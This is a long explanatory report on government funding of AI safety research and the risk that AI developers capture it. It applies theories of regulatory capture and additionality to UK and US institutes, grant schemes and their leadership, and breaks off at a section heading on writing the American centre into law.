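# Public Funding of AI Safety Research and the Risk of Capture by Developers

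## What public AI safety funding is for and what capture means

Public funding of AI safety research is government money for studying how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to measure and reduce that risk. Governments pay for this research because the companies that sell advanced AI hold most of the detailed knowledge about it. Without the research, a minister deciding whether a new model calls for new rules would have little to go on except the developer's own account. But public research programmes need the companies' models and often hire their former staff, and some may take their money. A programme set up to make governments less dependent on developers can therefore end up depending on them in new ways.

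### Developers, safety research and evaluations

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract or discuss chemistry, so its maker cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it. Safety research therefore covers a wide range of topics. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies how much AI systems can help someone mount a cyber attack. It also studies how people could keep control of a system that does not behave as they intended.

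An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, used to judge its risks. In a cyber evaluation, for instance, testers might have the model try to break into a closed practice network, then record how far it gets. In a test of safeguards, they try to get past the refusals of a model that may well have dangerous knowledge. In both cases the result depends on which tasks the testers set, how many attempts they allow and when they stop. A company that evaluates its own model makes all of those choices and, subject to any legal requirements, also decides which results to publish.

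Governments fund AI safety research in four ways. They can run their own institutes, as the UK does with AISI and the United States does with an AI testing centre in its Commerce Department. They can award research grants to universities and other outside groups. They can give researchers time on publicly funded computers, since experiments on large models cost more than many university departments can afford. They can also contribute to international scientific reports, in which researchers from many countries assess the evidence together.

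### Why a developer's own report is not enough

The company that builds a new model knows the most about it and has the most to gain from its release. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Dickinson (2026) argues that government agencies lack specialists. He cites the US Government Accountability Office, which in 2025 reported a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise and blamed uncompetitive pay. He adds that even an agency with good engineers would not know how customers use a product, how the company adjusts it after release, or which trade-offs the company has accepted. This knowledge does not transfer easily outside the firm.

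Officials who recognise the gaps ask the companies for help, and the companies, in Dickinson's words, "are not disinterested". They have reason to describe a problem in ways that lead to rules they already meet, and they often present their internal routines as best practice. A company can do this while reporting every result accurately, because it can influence the outcome by choosing which question to study.

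Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to existing general law, but his diagnosis does not depend on that conclusion. A court applying ordinary liability law to an accident involving AI still needs someone to explain the system, and the best-qualified witnesses still work for the defendant. Public research can train and employ specialists who can explain these systems, but how far they can match the defendant's witnesses depends on how much access companies give them.

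### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry, through its own efforts, gets regulation to serve it instead of the public. Most discussion of it starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler's central thesis was that, "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits most from how it works. He was arguing against the view that regulation exists mainly to protect the public.

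The state has a power to coerce that no company has. According to Stigler, an industry may want to use that power for four purposes: to obtain a subsidy, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (as butter producers would like to do with margarine), and fix prices. He thought any industry with enough political strength would try to control entry, and he used US oil import quotas to show why. The quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although he estimated that refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. They did not ask for cash because new refiners would have entered the business and claimed a share, whereas a quota kept the gain among existing firms.

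Stigler also tested his idea on trucks. In the early 1930s every US state limited their weight, at a time when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. If the limits reflected the strength of organised interests, he reasoned, they should be looser where many farmers had trucks and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear. He expected looser limits on good roads too, since the public would worry less about damage. He estimated, across the states:

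weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms) + c × (average rail haul) + d × (share of good roads)

All three factors worked in the direction he expected. They accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the estimate for roads was too imprecise to rely on. The pattern fits his theory but doesn't prove that railways wrote the limits. Texas and Louisiana provide more direct evidence. A truck there could carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

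In Stigler's account, voters tolerate such rules because they cannot vote on each one. They elect representatives with wide discretion, and a company with millions at stake watches those representatives far more closely than a customer who pays a few dollars extra does.

Later writers qualified the theory. According to the Conversable Economist blog post *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still burden small firms more than large ones. Proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The US banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer but also led many smaller banks to leave the market. An AI safety rule could likewise be worth having and still favour the largest developers.

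Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, a review of the economic literature, gives the term a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, which Dickinson quotes, capture is any influence of special interests on what the state does, whatever form the state's action takes. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. The broad sense suits the funding of AI research better, because a research institute or grant programme may shape what the government does without writing any rules.

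Interest groups influence almost every policy, so a broad definition of capture would apply to nearly all of them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore use a stricter one. They define capture as regulation being repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, where the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Someone who alleges capture should state what the public interest was, in a form that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

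Few allegations of capture pass this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the Commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only one interested observer's prediction. They fault Stigler for a related habit of inferring a law's purpose from who benefits. Regulation always shifts money from some people to others, so some people will always benefit.

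They also separate strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no rule, or with an entirely new rule and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of a rule that still does more good than harm. Weak capture therefore calls for repairing the rule rather than abolishing it.

### Information capture and cultural capture

An industry can gain influence without offering anyone money or a job if officials depend on its facts or cannot cope with the volume of its submissions. This is called information capture. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) concentrates on volume. US agencies must by law consider everything that interested parties send them about a proposed rule, however long the submissions are. Groups with less money stop reading, then stop taking part, and the agency hears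 mainly from those who can afford to continue.

A local planning office illustrates both forms. A supermarket chain wants to build on the edge of a town and sends the office 3,000 pages of traffic and drainage studies. The two planning officers have no traffic model, and the neighbours cannot pay for a rival study. Only people working for the supermarket can explain which pages matter.

Wagner adds that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure, and even when no company is trying to manipulate them. Carpenter and Moss would not count a case without intent as capture. The public may lose just as much in such a case, but looking for culprits will not help if nobody intended the result. Limiting what participants may submit might.

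Cultural capture is influence that an industry gains because officials share its outlook, social circle or sense of status. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, developed the idea to explain why US bank regulators so often sided with banks before the crisis that began in 2007. His example is a meeting between an agency employee and a lawyer for an investment bank. They went to the same law school, so the employee sees her as part of the same group. She earns several times as much, which makes the employee take her opinions more seriously, and their children attend the same school, so the two will meet again. Each of these facts makes the employee a little more likely to accept her argument, though none of them bears on whether it is right.

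Kwak supports the point with laboratory experiments. In one, experimenters labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz. The labels were effectively random, but other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new consumer finance agency. A bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's own regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

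Kwak concedes that usually nobody can prove that cultural capture decided a policy. People hold beliefs for several reasons at once, and the regulators who favoured deregulation had respectable economic arguments for it. The idea is more useful for choosing precautions than for accusing particular officials.

### Three separate worries

People arguing about developers' influence often conflate three worries: that whoever supplies money or access skews the research, that safety rules favour the companies they bind, and that the state benefits from the companies' success. A remedy for one may not address the others. For example, a government could refuse all company money for its research and still write rules that only the richest developers can afford to follow.

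Companies can influence safety research even before any rules exist. A company that pays for a study may influence which question the researchers ask, and one that lends an unreleased model can decide which version they see, for how long, and whether to invite them again. Much of AISI's work depends on such pre-deployment access, which is permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release. This access also gives researchers a reason to think about the next invitation when they word an unwelcome finding. That is a risk of the arrangement, not evidence that AISI has softened a result. The remedy is to agree on terms for funding and access that cover who picks the questions, who may publish, and what happens if the company withdraws.

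Stigler studied rules that favour the companies they bind, as did Kevin Wei and colleagues, who interviewed AI experts for a 2024 study. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture need not involve corruption. It also notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new ones to shut out rivals, which is a reason not to assume that every developer who asks for regulation wants a barrier. Dickinson's example, California's 2018 privacy law, is mixed. Companies lobbied to reshape the bill instead of killing it, and large firms could absorb its costs more easily than small ones, but he acknowledges that it gave users real new rights. If his account is right, this was weak capture. The remedy is to change who takes part in writing the rules. Wagner, for example, proposes that courts defer more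 readily to an agency when a balanced range of groups has engaged with its rule, and that appointed advocates speak for interests that would otherwise be unrepresented.

A government that gains from the companies' success has a reason to go easy on them even if nobody lobbies it. It might own shares in a developer, or one of its agencies might earn income from the companies. Kwak describes the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which seems to have courted fee-paying banks with the promise of lax regulation, and which let one of them, IndyMac, backdate new capital so that it looked sounder than it was. This may not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because some of the pressure for lax regulation came from the regulator itself. The remedy is to remove the financial interest, or at least to keep it away from the people who decide on safety. Better research does little to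 solve this problem, because an official with money at stake can read an accurate report and still decide against it.

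## Deciding which research the public should pay for

A government that funds AI safety research can't afford every proposal. Developers already pay for some of this research because they lose sales when a model leaks customers' data or gives dangerous advice. Public money achieves most when it goes to studies that would benefit many people but that no company has enough reason to fund.

### Why companies leave useful studies unfunded

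In this invented example, a study of how often AI models mislead doctors would cost £10m. It would be worth £3m to each of four developers, who could improve their products, and £40m to the public, who would suffer fewer medical errors. A developer that paid the full cost itself would lose £7m.

If the four split the £10m bill equally, each would pay £2.5m for a benefit worth £3m, and their combined gain would be £2m. But each would rather get the benefit for nothing while the others pay. The other three would not cover the missing share, because each would then pay about £3.3m for a £3m benefit. The deal therefore needs all four, and any one of them can hold out for a smaller share. Legal fees and the cost of negotiating who sees the results first could easily use up the £2m gain.

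For society as a whole, the study is worth:

(4 × £3m) + £40m = £52m

That is £42m more than it costs. The developers leave out the public's £40m because nobody pays them for it. Economists call a benefit to outsiders a spillover. Published research often has large spillovers, since any number of people can use a finding and its author cannot easily charge them.

Companies sometimes share the cost of safety research. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 grantees who had received more than $5m between them. Because companies can agree to fund some studies together, a government can't assume that a study will go unfunded without its help.

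### Testing whether public money adds anything

Additionality is the research that happens only because of public money. Suppose the four developers were about to sign their deal when the government offered to pay the £10m instead. The same study would appear, the developers would keep their money, and the public money would have produced no additional research.

Officials rarely know what companies would have done, so they have to estimate it. If p is the probability that the developers would have paid, the public's expected gain from spending £10m is:

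(1 − p) × £40m − £10m

If the developers would certainly not have paid for the study, the public gains £30m. If there is a 50% chance that they would have paid, the expected gain is £10m. At 75% the public breaks even, and above that it should expect to lose, even if the study is good. These figures hold only if a company-funded study would have come out just as soon and just as openly. A developer might instead have started three years later or kept the results to itself, in which case public money would buy earlier or wider access to the findings.

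British funders write this test into their rules. AISI's *Grants* asks applicants to one of its schemes for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that backs high-risk research, chooses aims that it thinks others are unlikely to achieve without it. Applicants naturally claim to pass the test, so the funder needs to judge for itself what companies are likely to do.

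### Which research passes

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers need such methods for their own products, because few customers would give an assistant access to their bank account if it ignored instructions. Public money for a method that improves next year's model will therefore often replace money the company would have spent. The case for public funding is stronger for problems that today's customers don't notice, such as how to supervise a system whose work no human can check. In a July 2025 UK government press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment "under-resourced". He may be right about the field as a whole, but a funder still has to find the parts that companies neglect.

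Public funding is easier to justify for independent replication. A developer can't independently replicate its own safety test, and a rival that repeated the test would profit from a bad result. University researchers have no such stake, but they seldom win promotion by repeating someone else's experiment, so they may need a grant to do it.

Studies of how AI affects hospitals, power grids and other social systems also tend to pass the test. A developer has reason to study its own model, but much less reason to study what happens when a hospital uses three companies' models, or when nurses lose the habit of working without them. The test should also cover other possible funders, since a grid operator or a medical software supplier may have good commercial reasons to pay for part of this work.

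Some results would embarrass a developer. If the study in the example cost one of the four developers £20m in lost sales, while the other three still gained £3m each, the four together would lose £11m even if somebody else paid for the study. The public would still gain £40m. Such a study is very likely to need public money, but it may also need the help of the company that would lose sales.

Long-horizon theory is research that may not be useful for many years, if ever. A company that pays for a theorem can't stop its rivals from using it after publication, so it has little reason to pay. But companies may also ignore a theory because it is unlikely to work. Additionality means only that public money would not duplicate private money, so a funder must judge separately whether the research is worth doing.

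### What governments have bought

AISI's first scheme, Systemic AI Safety Grants, focused on social systems. The government announced up to £8.5m for it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. Quinn, in *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research*, put the first phase at £4m, which equals 20 grants of £200,000, the maximum. The government planned to make the first awards in February 2025.

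AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes the selection. More than 300 groups applied, and over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82. An expert panel then assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. One project covers the oversight of language models in clinics, another AI in high-hazard workplaces, and a third the way AI agents compete or cooperate in telecom networks. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending emails or booking travel.)

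Some projects pass the test less clearly. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* describes a grant to Adel Bibi and colleagues for ways to evaluate and certify agents that operate computers. Bibi notes that many companies already use agents at scale, so the firms selling them have their own reasons to want better tests. But a developer's test of its own agent would not be independent, and neutral certification methods would help buyers compare products.

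AISI could check additionality by following up the 62 shortlisted projects it turned down. If most of them found money elsewhere and went ahead, the winners might well have done the same without a grant. If most never started, the grants probably made a difference. The comparison would be imperfect, since the winners were presumably stronger and so more attractive to other funders, but it would be better evidence than the applicants' assurances.

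AISI's second scheme, the £5m Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 to universities and non-profit organisations worldwide, with a closing date of 1 August 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025). It offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. AISI staff work with shortlisted applicants to refine their proposals, so the government has a direct say in the research questions. The topics include protecting critical infrastructure and keeping human control over systems that act on their own. Developers also need answers on human control, so it is harder to show that public money in that area pays for research they would not have funded themselves.

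ARIA has made a much larger investment in theory. Its Safeguarded AI programme, worth £59m according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. It aims to let people rely on an AI system's work without having to trust the system. For a power grid, engineers would write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves and a specification of the limits it must stay within. An AI system would then design a controller and produce a proof that the controller respects those limits. A small program, simple enough for people to inspect, would check the proof. The grid could still fail despite a valid proof if the model is wrong, so people would have to examine the model and the specification carefully.

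The theory projects draw on some of the most abstract parts of mathematics, and are together meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing such models and proofs. Developers seem very unlikely to pay for that.

The same programme is a rare public example of a funder acting on the additionality test. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning abilities that its method needs. In November 2025 David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, stopped the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had beaten his expectations, and that he now expected many of these abilities to arrive soon "by default". Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that ARIA moved the £18m set aside for this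 work to its software tools. Dalrymple's forecast could prove wrong, but he made it before ARIA spent the money. His decision suggests that funders should repeat the test during a programme, because companies may be about to do work that they were neglecting in 2024.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in February 2023. It planned to spend $20m over two fiscal years, together with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This rule is a rough test of whether research would happen without public money, since companies already compete on performance. In one announcement, NSF listed 11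 projects worth $10.9m, including one on keeping AI-controlled power systems safe during rare events. NSF has since archived the programme.

NSF's current programme in this area is AI Forge, announced in June 2026 with DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI. It covers research on how models reach decisions, how to keep them under control and how to defend them against attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the spending much as the invented example does, arguing that these problems lack "immediate commercial payoff" and so remain "underfunded and under-explored". The list of problems was settled partly at a workshop with eight frontier AI companies. Companies can point out what they are not working on, which helps with additionality, but they are less likely to suggest studies that would embarrass them.

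AI Forge is still a young programme. Its projects last 12 months, with budgets of up to $1.5m each in the first round. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* set out the problems for a second round and gave 23 October 2026 as the date for a new schedule, but named no funded projects. The wider outlook for American research grants is poor. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that federal science funding would fall in 2027 and that lawmakers had questioned the White House's science adviser about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. The $5 billion in the headline is for using AI in science, not for AI safety research.

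### The subsidy objection

Critics can object that public funding for safety research covers part of the developers' product costs. They can cite the UK government's July 2025 press release, which said that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", namely lack of trust, and presented the Challenge Fund as a way to raise public trust and adoption. If customers won't buy AI systems until the systems behave reliably, then making them reliable is an ordinary cost of doing business, as crash tests are for a car maker. In the invented example, the four developers receive £12m of benefit from a £10m study without paying anything.

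American officials are even more direct about what companies could gain. DARPA's *AI Forge* promises developers the "brainpower" of top university researchers, greater credibility in national security and a chance to help shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified. This last benefit goes beyond a subsidy because it gives companies influence over the methods that others may later use to judge them.

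Safety research can also make models more capable. Dalrymple expects developers to use ARIA's free tools to train models that are better at mathematical proof. He sees this as a benefit for both sides, because better models would make the tools more useful. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast could reasonably disagree.

The main reply to the objection is that a company can gain without the public losing. If the developers would not have funded the study, the public still receives £40m of benefit for its £10m. Refusing to pay because the developers would also gain £12m would leave the public £30m worse off.

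This reply depends on additionality and on the results being open and useful to others. The funders' rules on openness are fairly good. ARIA makes its tools open-source or freely licensed by default, though some applications built with them may remain proprietary. AI Forge expects projects to use licences that let anyone reuse the work. Openness also limits favouritism, because an open safety method benefits newcomers too, unlike the oil import quotas that Stigler described.

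Even when results are open, a method that works only on very large models is most useful to the few companies that have them. The subsidy objection is therefore strongest against alignment methods that developers need for their next products, and weakest against replication and studies of hospitals. Governments can recover some of the cost by asking developers to contribute, as AISI does in its Alignment Project, which had raised £27m when it announced its first 60 grants.

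### Public grants beside private spending

The public sums are tiny compared with what technology companies spend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and got a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. Capital spending is money for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Safeguarded AI, the first phase of the systemic grants, the Challenge Fund and NSF's planned $20m add up to about $108m, if a pound is worth $1.30, which the four companies would spend in about 80 minutes at the forecast rate.

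The comparison is striking but is a poor guide to how much public research is enough. It compares multi-year grants with one year of construction. The $720 billion is not a research budget, and part of it is unrelated to frontier AI. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not among the four companies. It would be fairer to compare the grants with what developers spend on safety research, but even that would not show how much public research is needed. If the four companies doubled their planned construction, the ratio would halve, but a study of AI in clinics would cost the same.

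A better way to set the budget is to keep funding studies as long as the next one is likely to add more public benefit than it costs, after allowing for the chance that someone else would have paid for it. Funding all 82 projects on AISI's shortlist at the maximum grant would have cost £16.4m instead of £4m. Whether the extra £12.4m would have been well spent depends on how good the other 62 proposals were and how many of them went ahead without AISI's money.

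As developers spend more on building larger models, realistic experiments on them may need more computing power, and a grant of £200,000 may no longer pay for a useful test. AI Forge addresses this by supplying cloud computing and access to models on top of the project budget. Money can't immediately increase the number of qualified researchers, but a shortage of interested universities does not seem to be the main obstacle, since DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about AI Forge.

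## Setting up a government research institute

Grants work well for research that a university can do in its own laboratories, but less well for testing a model before its release or advising a minister in the week that a developer reports an accident. For those tasks a government needs permanent staff, some with security clearance, so it usually sets up an institute. Its founders must decide where to put it, whether to create it by law, how long to fund it, and whether it may give orders to companies. These choices affect how much the institute depends on developers and how easily a politician can later redirect or close it.

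### The main design choices

An institute inside a ministry can start work quickly because it uses the ministry's payroll, offices and lawyers. Its staff hear about decisions while ministers are still making them, and they can see secret intelligence, such as reports on a foreign hacking group. But they work for the minister, who can change their research topics, replace their director or hold back a report. An arm's-length body has its own board and hires its own staff, so ministers influence it mainly through appointments and its budget. ARIA, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme, is one example. However, ministers may not think to consult an arm's-length body, and its researchers may then learn about a new AI law too late to correct its technical mistakes.

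Ministers can create an institute within weeks by a simple decision, and can change it just as quickly when the technology changes. An Act of Parliament or Congress takes much longer, and parts of it may be out of date by the time it passes, but a new minister can't undo it alone. The Act that created ARIA in 2022 stops ministers from dissolving it during its first ten years. An Act can also give a director a fixed term, or require a minister who dismisses the director to explain why. It gives little protection against budget cuts, since a legislature can leave the Act in force and cut the institute's funding to almost nothing.

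Annual funding lets a legislature stop paying for an institute that turns out to be useless. It also makes recruitment harder. Suppose an institute has money for one year and a 90% chance of renewal each year after that. The chance that it still has money in its fifth year is:

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

A researcher with a secure job at a developer may not want to leave it for a less secure one with a lower salary. A multi-year budget makes the institute's jobs more secure, and makes it harder for a minister to respond to an unwelcome report by cutting funding the following spring. But the government may end up paying for work that no longer serves a purpose, so a long budget needs reviews along the way, like the one that led ARIA to move £18m to other work.

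The last choice is whether the institute should only do research or should regulate as well. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does both. It crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the results, and sets national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The people who discover a fault there work alongside the people who can order a repair, whereas a research-only institute has to persuade somebody else to act. However, a developer may be more willing to show its weaknesses to scientists who can't fine it. Scientists who don't write the rules also have no incentive to conclude that the rules are working.

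American politicians are arguing about this choice. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make reviews compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an agency with too few testers could lose its power to stop a release.

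### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government chose to set up its institute quickly, and did so in just over six months without an Act of Parliament. In April 2023 it announced £100m for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became the taskforce's chair that June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In November, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

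The government could change the institute as easily as it had created it, without a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change, which may well have been true for most of its staff. But anyone who thought a biased model could wrongly deny people a loan or a welfare payment had reason to object.

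Under its new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI) still lists research on alignment and control, and on how AI could influence people's views, as well as on weapons and crime. It sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has £66m per financial year, along with what it calls "long-term resourcing commitments". It employs more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. It has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion, far more computing power than a grant-holder with £200,000 could buy.

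Several of the leaders AISI listed in mid-2026 came from developers. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Hiring from developers brings in knowledge that the civil service lacks. It also creates the conditions for the cultural capture that Kwak described among bank regulators, though having worked for a developer doesn't prove that someone still shares its views.

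Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so if AISI finds something alarming, she can tell the prime minister without going through the department. Her two roles also put her close to both the testing of models and the politics of AI, and a prime minister who wanted good news from the testers could easily ask her for it. There is no sign that this has happened, but AISI's place in government does not prevent it.

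On 24 October 2026, four days before its annual budget, the government promised AISI an additional £120m. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the sum but not the number of years it must cover. If AISI received it all in one year, its budget would almost triple, from £66m to £186m. Spread over three years, the money would add £40m a year, or 61%, and over five years it would add £24m a year, or 36%. A one-year increase would pay for computing or equipment, but a director could not safely rely on it to offer permanent jobs.

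The promise came two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Budgets that grow after an alarm may shrink when people stop worrying, which is a good reason to ask for a multi-year commitment while ministers are still concerned. The government also promised £100m for a new national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, but that laboratory is a separate body, so the money should not count as funding for AISI.

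### The American centre and its directors

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate. The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name and mission statement, as MeriTalk reported. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and the administration moved its emphasis from "safety" to "innovation", according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

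Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. By mid-October the centre had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI receives $10m a year, about one-eighth of the British AISI's budget, according to ABC News. AISI's published budget of £66m, or about $86m at $1.30 to the pound, gives a similar ratio. If the extra £120m covers three years, AISI will have nearly 14 times as much a year as CAISI, even though the largest developers are American. The $10m is also a maximum, since Congress gave the centre "up to" that sum for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

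The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a department official said that it had decided to move in a different direction, and the department picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Straight Arrow News also blames his ties to Anthropic and says he lasted four days.

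Both accounts may be true, because the department could have changed direction after the White House objected. In its account, the department does not explain why the candidate it had just selected was no longer suitable.

If the Post is right, the decision looks more like a political quarrel with Anthropic than a precaution against capture. The centre tests Anthropic's models, and a director who used to work at the company might go easy on them. But the centre tests OpenAI's models too, and the reported objection concerned only Anthropic. A government worried about former employers would normally publish a rule that applied to all of them, such as a waiting period or a ban on handling the former employer's models. The administration has also clashed with Anthropic elsewhere. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export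 restrictions that affected the company, after a dispute involving its models and the Pentagon.

That episode also shows a problem with placing a testing centre inside a powerful ministry. The department that asks Anthropic to hand over unreleased models voluntarily can also restrict the company's exports. A developer in that position may cooperate out of fear or hold back out of caution, and either reaction makes it harder for its engineers and the government's to speak frankly.

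Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over in late April. He resigned about three months later, in July, as The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) first reported, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while remaining director of NIST. In early November the centre still had no permanent head, and it had lost other staff and stopped publishing its research.

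An acting director can keep an office running, but Raman also has the rest of NIST to manage. A developer negotiating over a difficult test has less reason to settle with someone who may be replaced next month. Hiring is probably harder too, because candidates want to know who they will work for.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA, which carried the report on 12 October, could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage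 the centre. If so, they became involved at about the time Burns left and Fall arrived.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. The two reports cite different unnamed sources and describe a change in the same direction, but neither makes clear whether the new reporting line is in writing.

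Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, told the agency that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts could do this work. In a hypothetical case, the centre finds that a new American model can break into hospital networks a week before its launch. The president has just praised its developer. An adviser phones the lead tester and suggests that the summary describe the result as "preliminary". The tester has no permanent director to turn to, and because the reporting line is informal, no document records who asked for the change.

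Such a finding may also conflict with the White House's own goal of keeping the United States ahead in AI. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to pursue that goal and coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which answers to the president and his chief of staff. A test result that delays an American model by a month is awkward for officials trying to keep the country ahead, even if no company complains to them.

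Supporters of the move think that being closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the White House's decision-making on AI. This argument is reasonable, because CAISI has a role in the administration's plan for testing frontier models before release, and a warning is useless unless it reaches someone who can act on it within the 30 days. The British taskforce also benefited from being close to a prime minister, who gave it £100m and a summit at which to present its work.

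If the hopeful view is right, the centre's budget should rise and it should get a permanent director, both of which outsiders can check. Neither had happened by 8 November, though a few weeks is a short time to judge by. The critics' fear is harder to check, because a softened report looks much like one that was mild from the start. Someone would have to compare the testers' draft with the final version, and the public sees neither if the centre publishes nothing.

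### Writing the American centre into law

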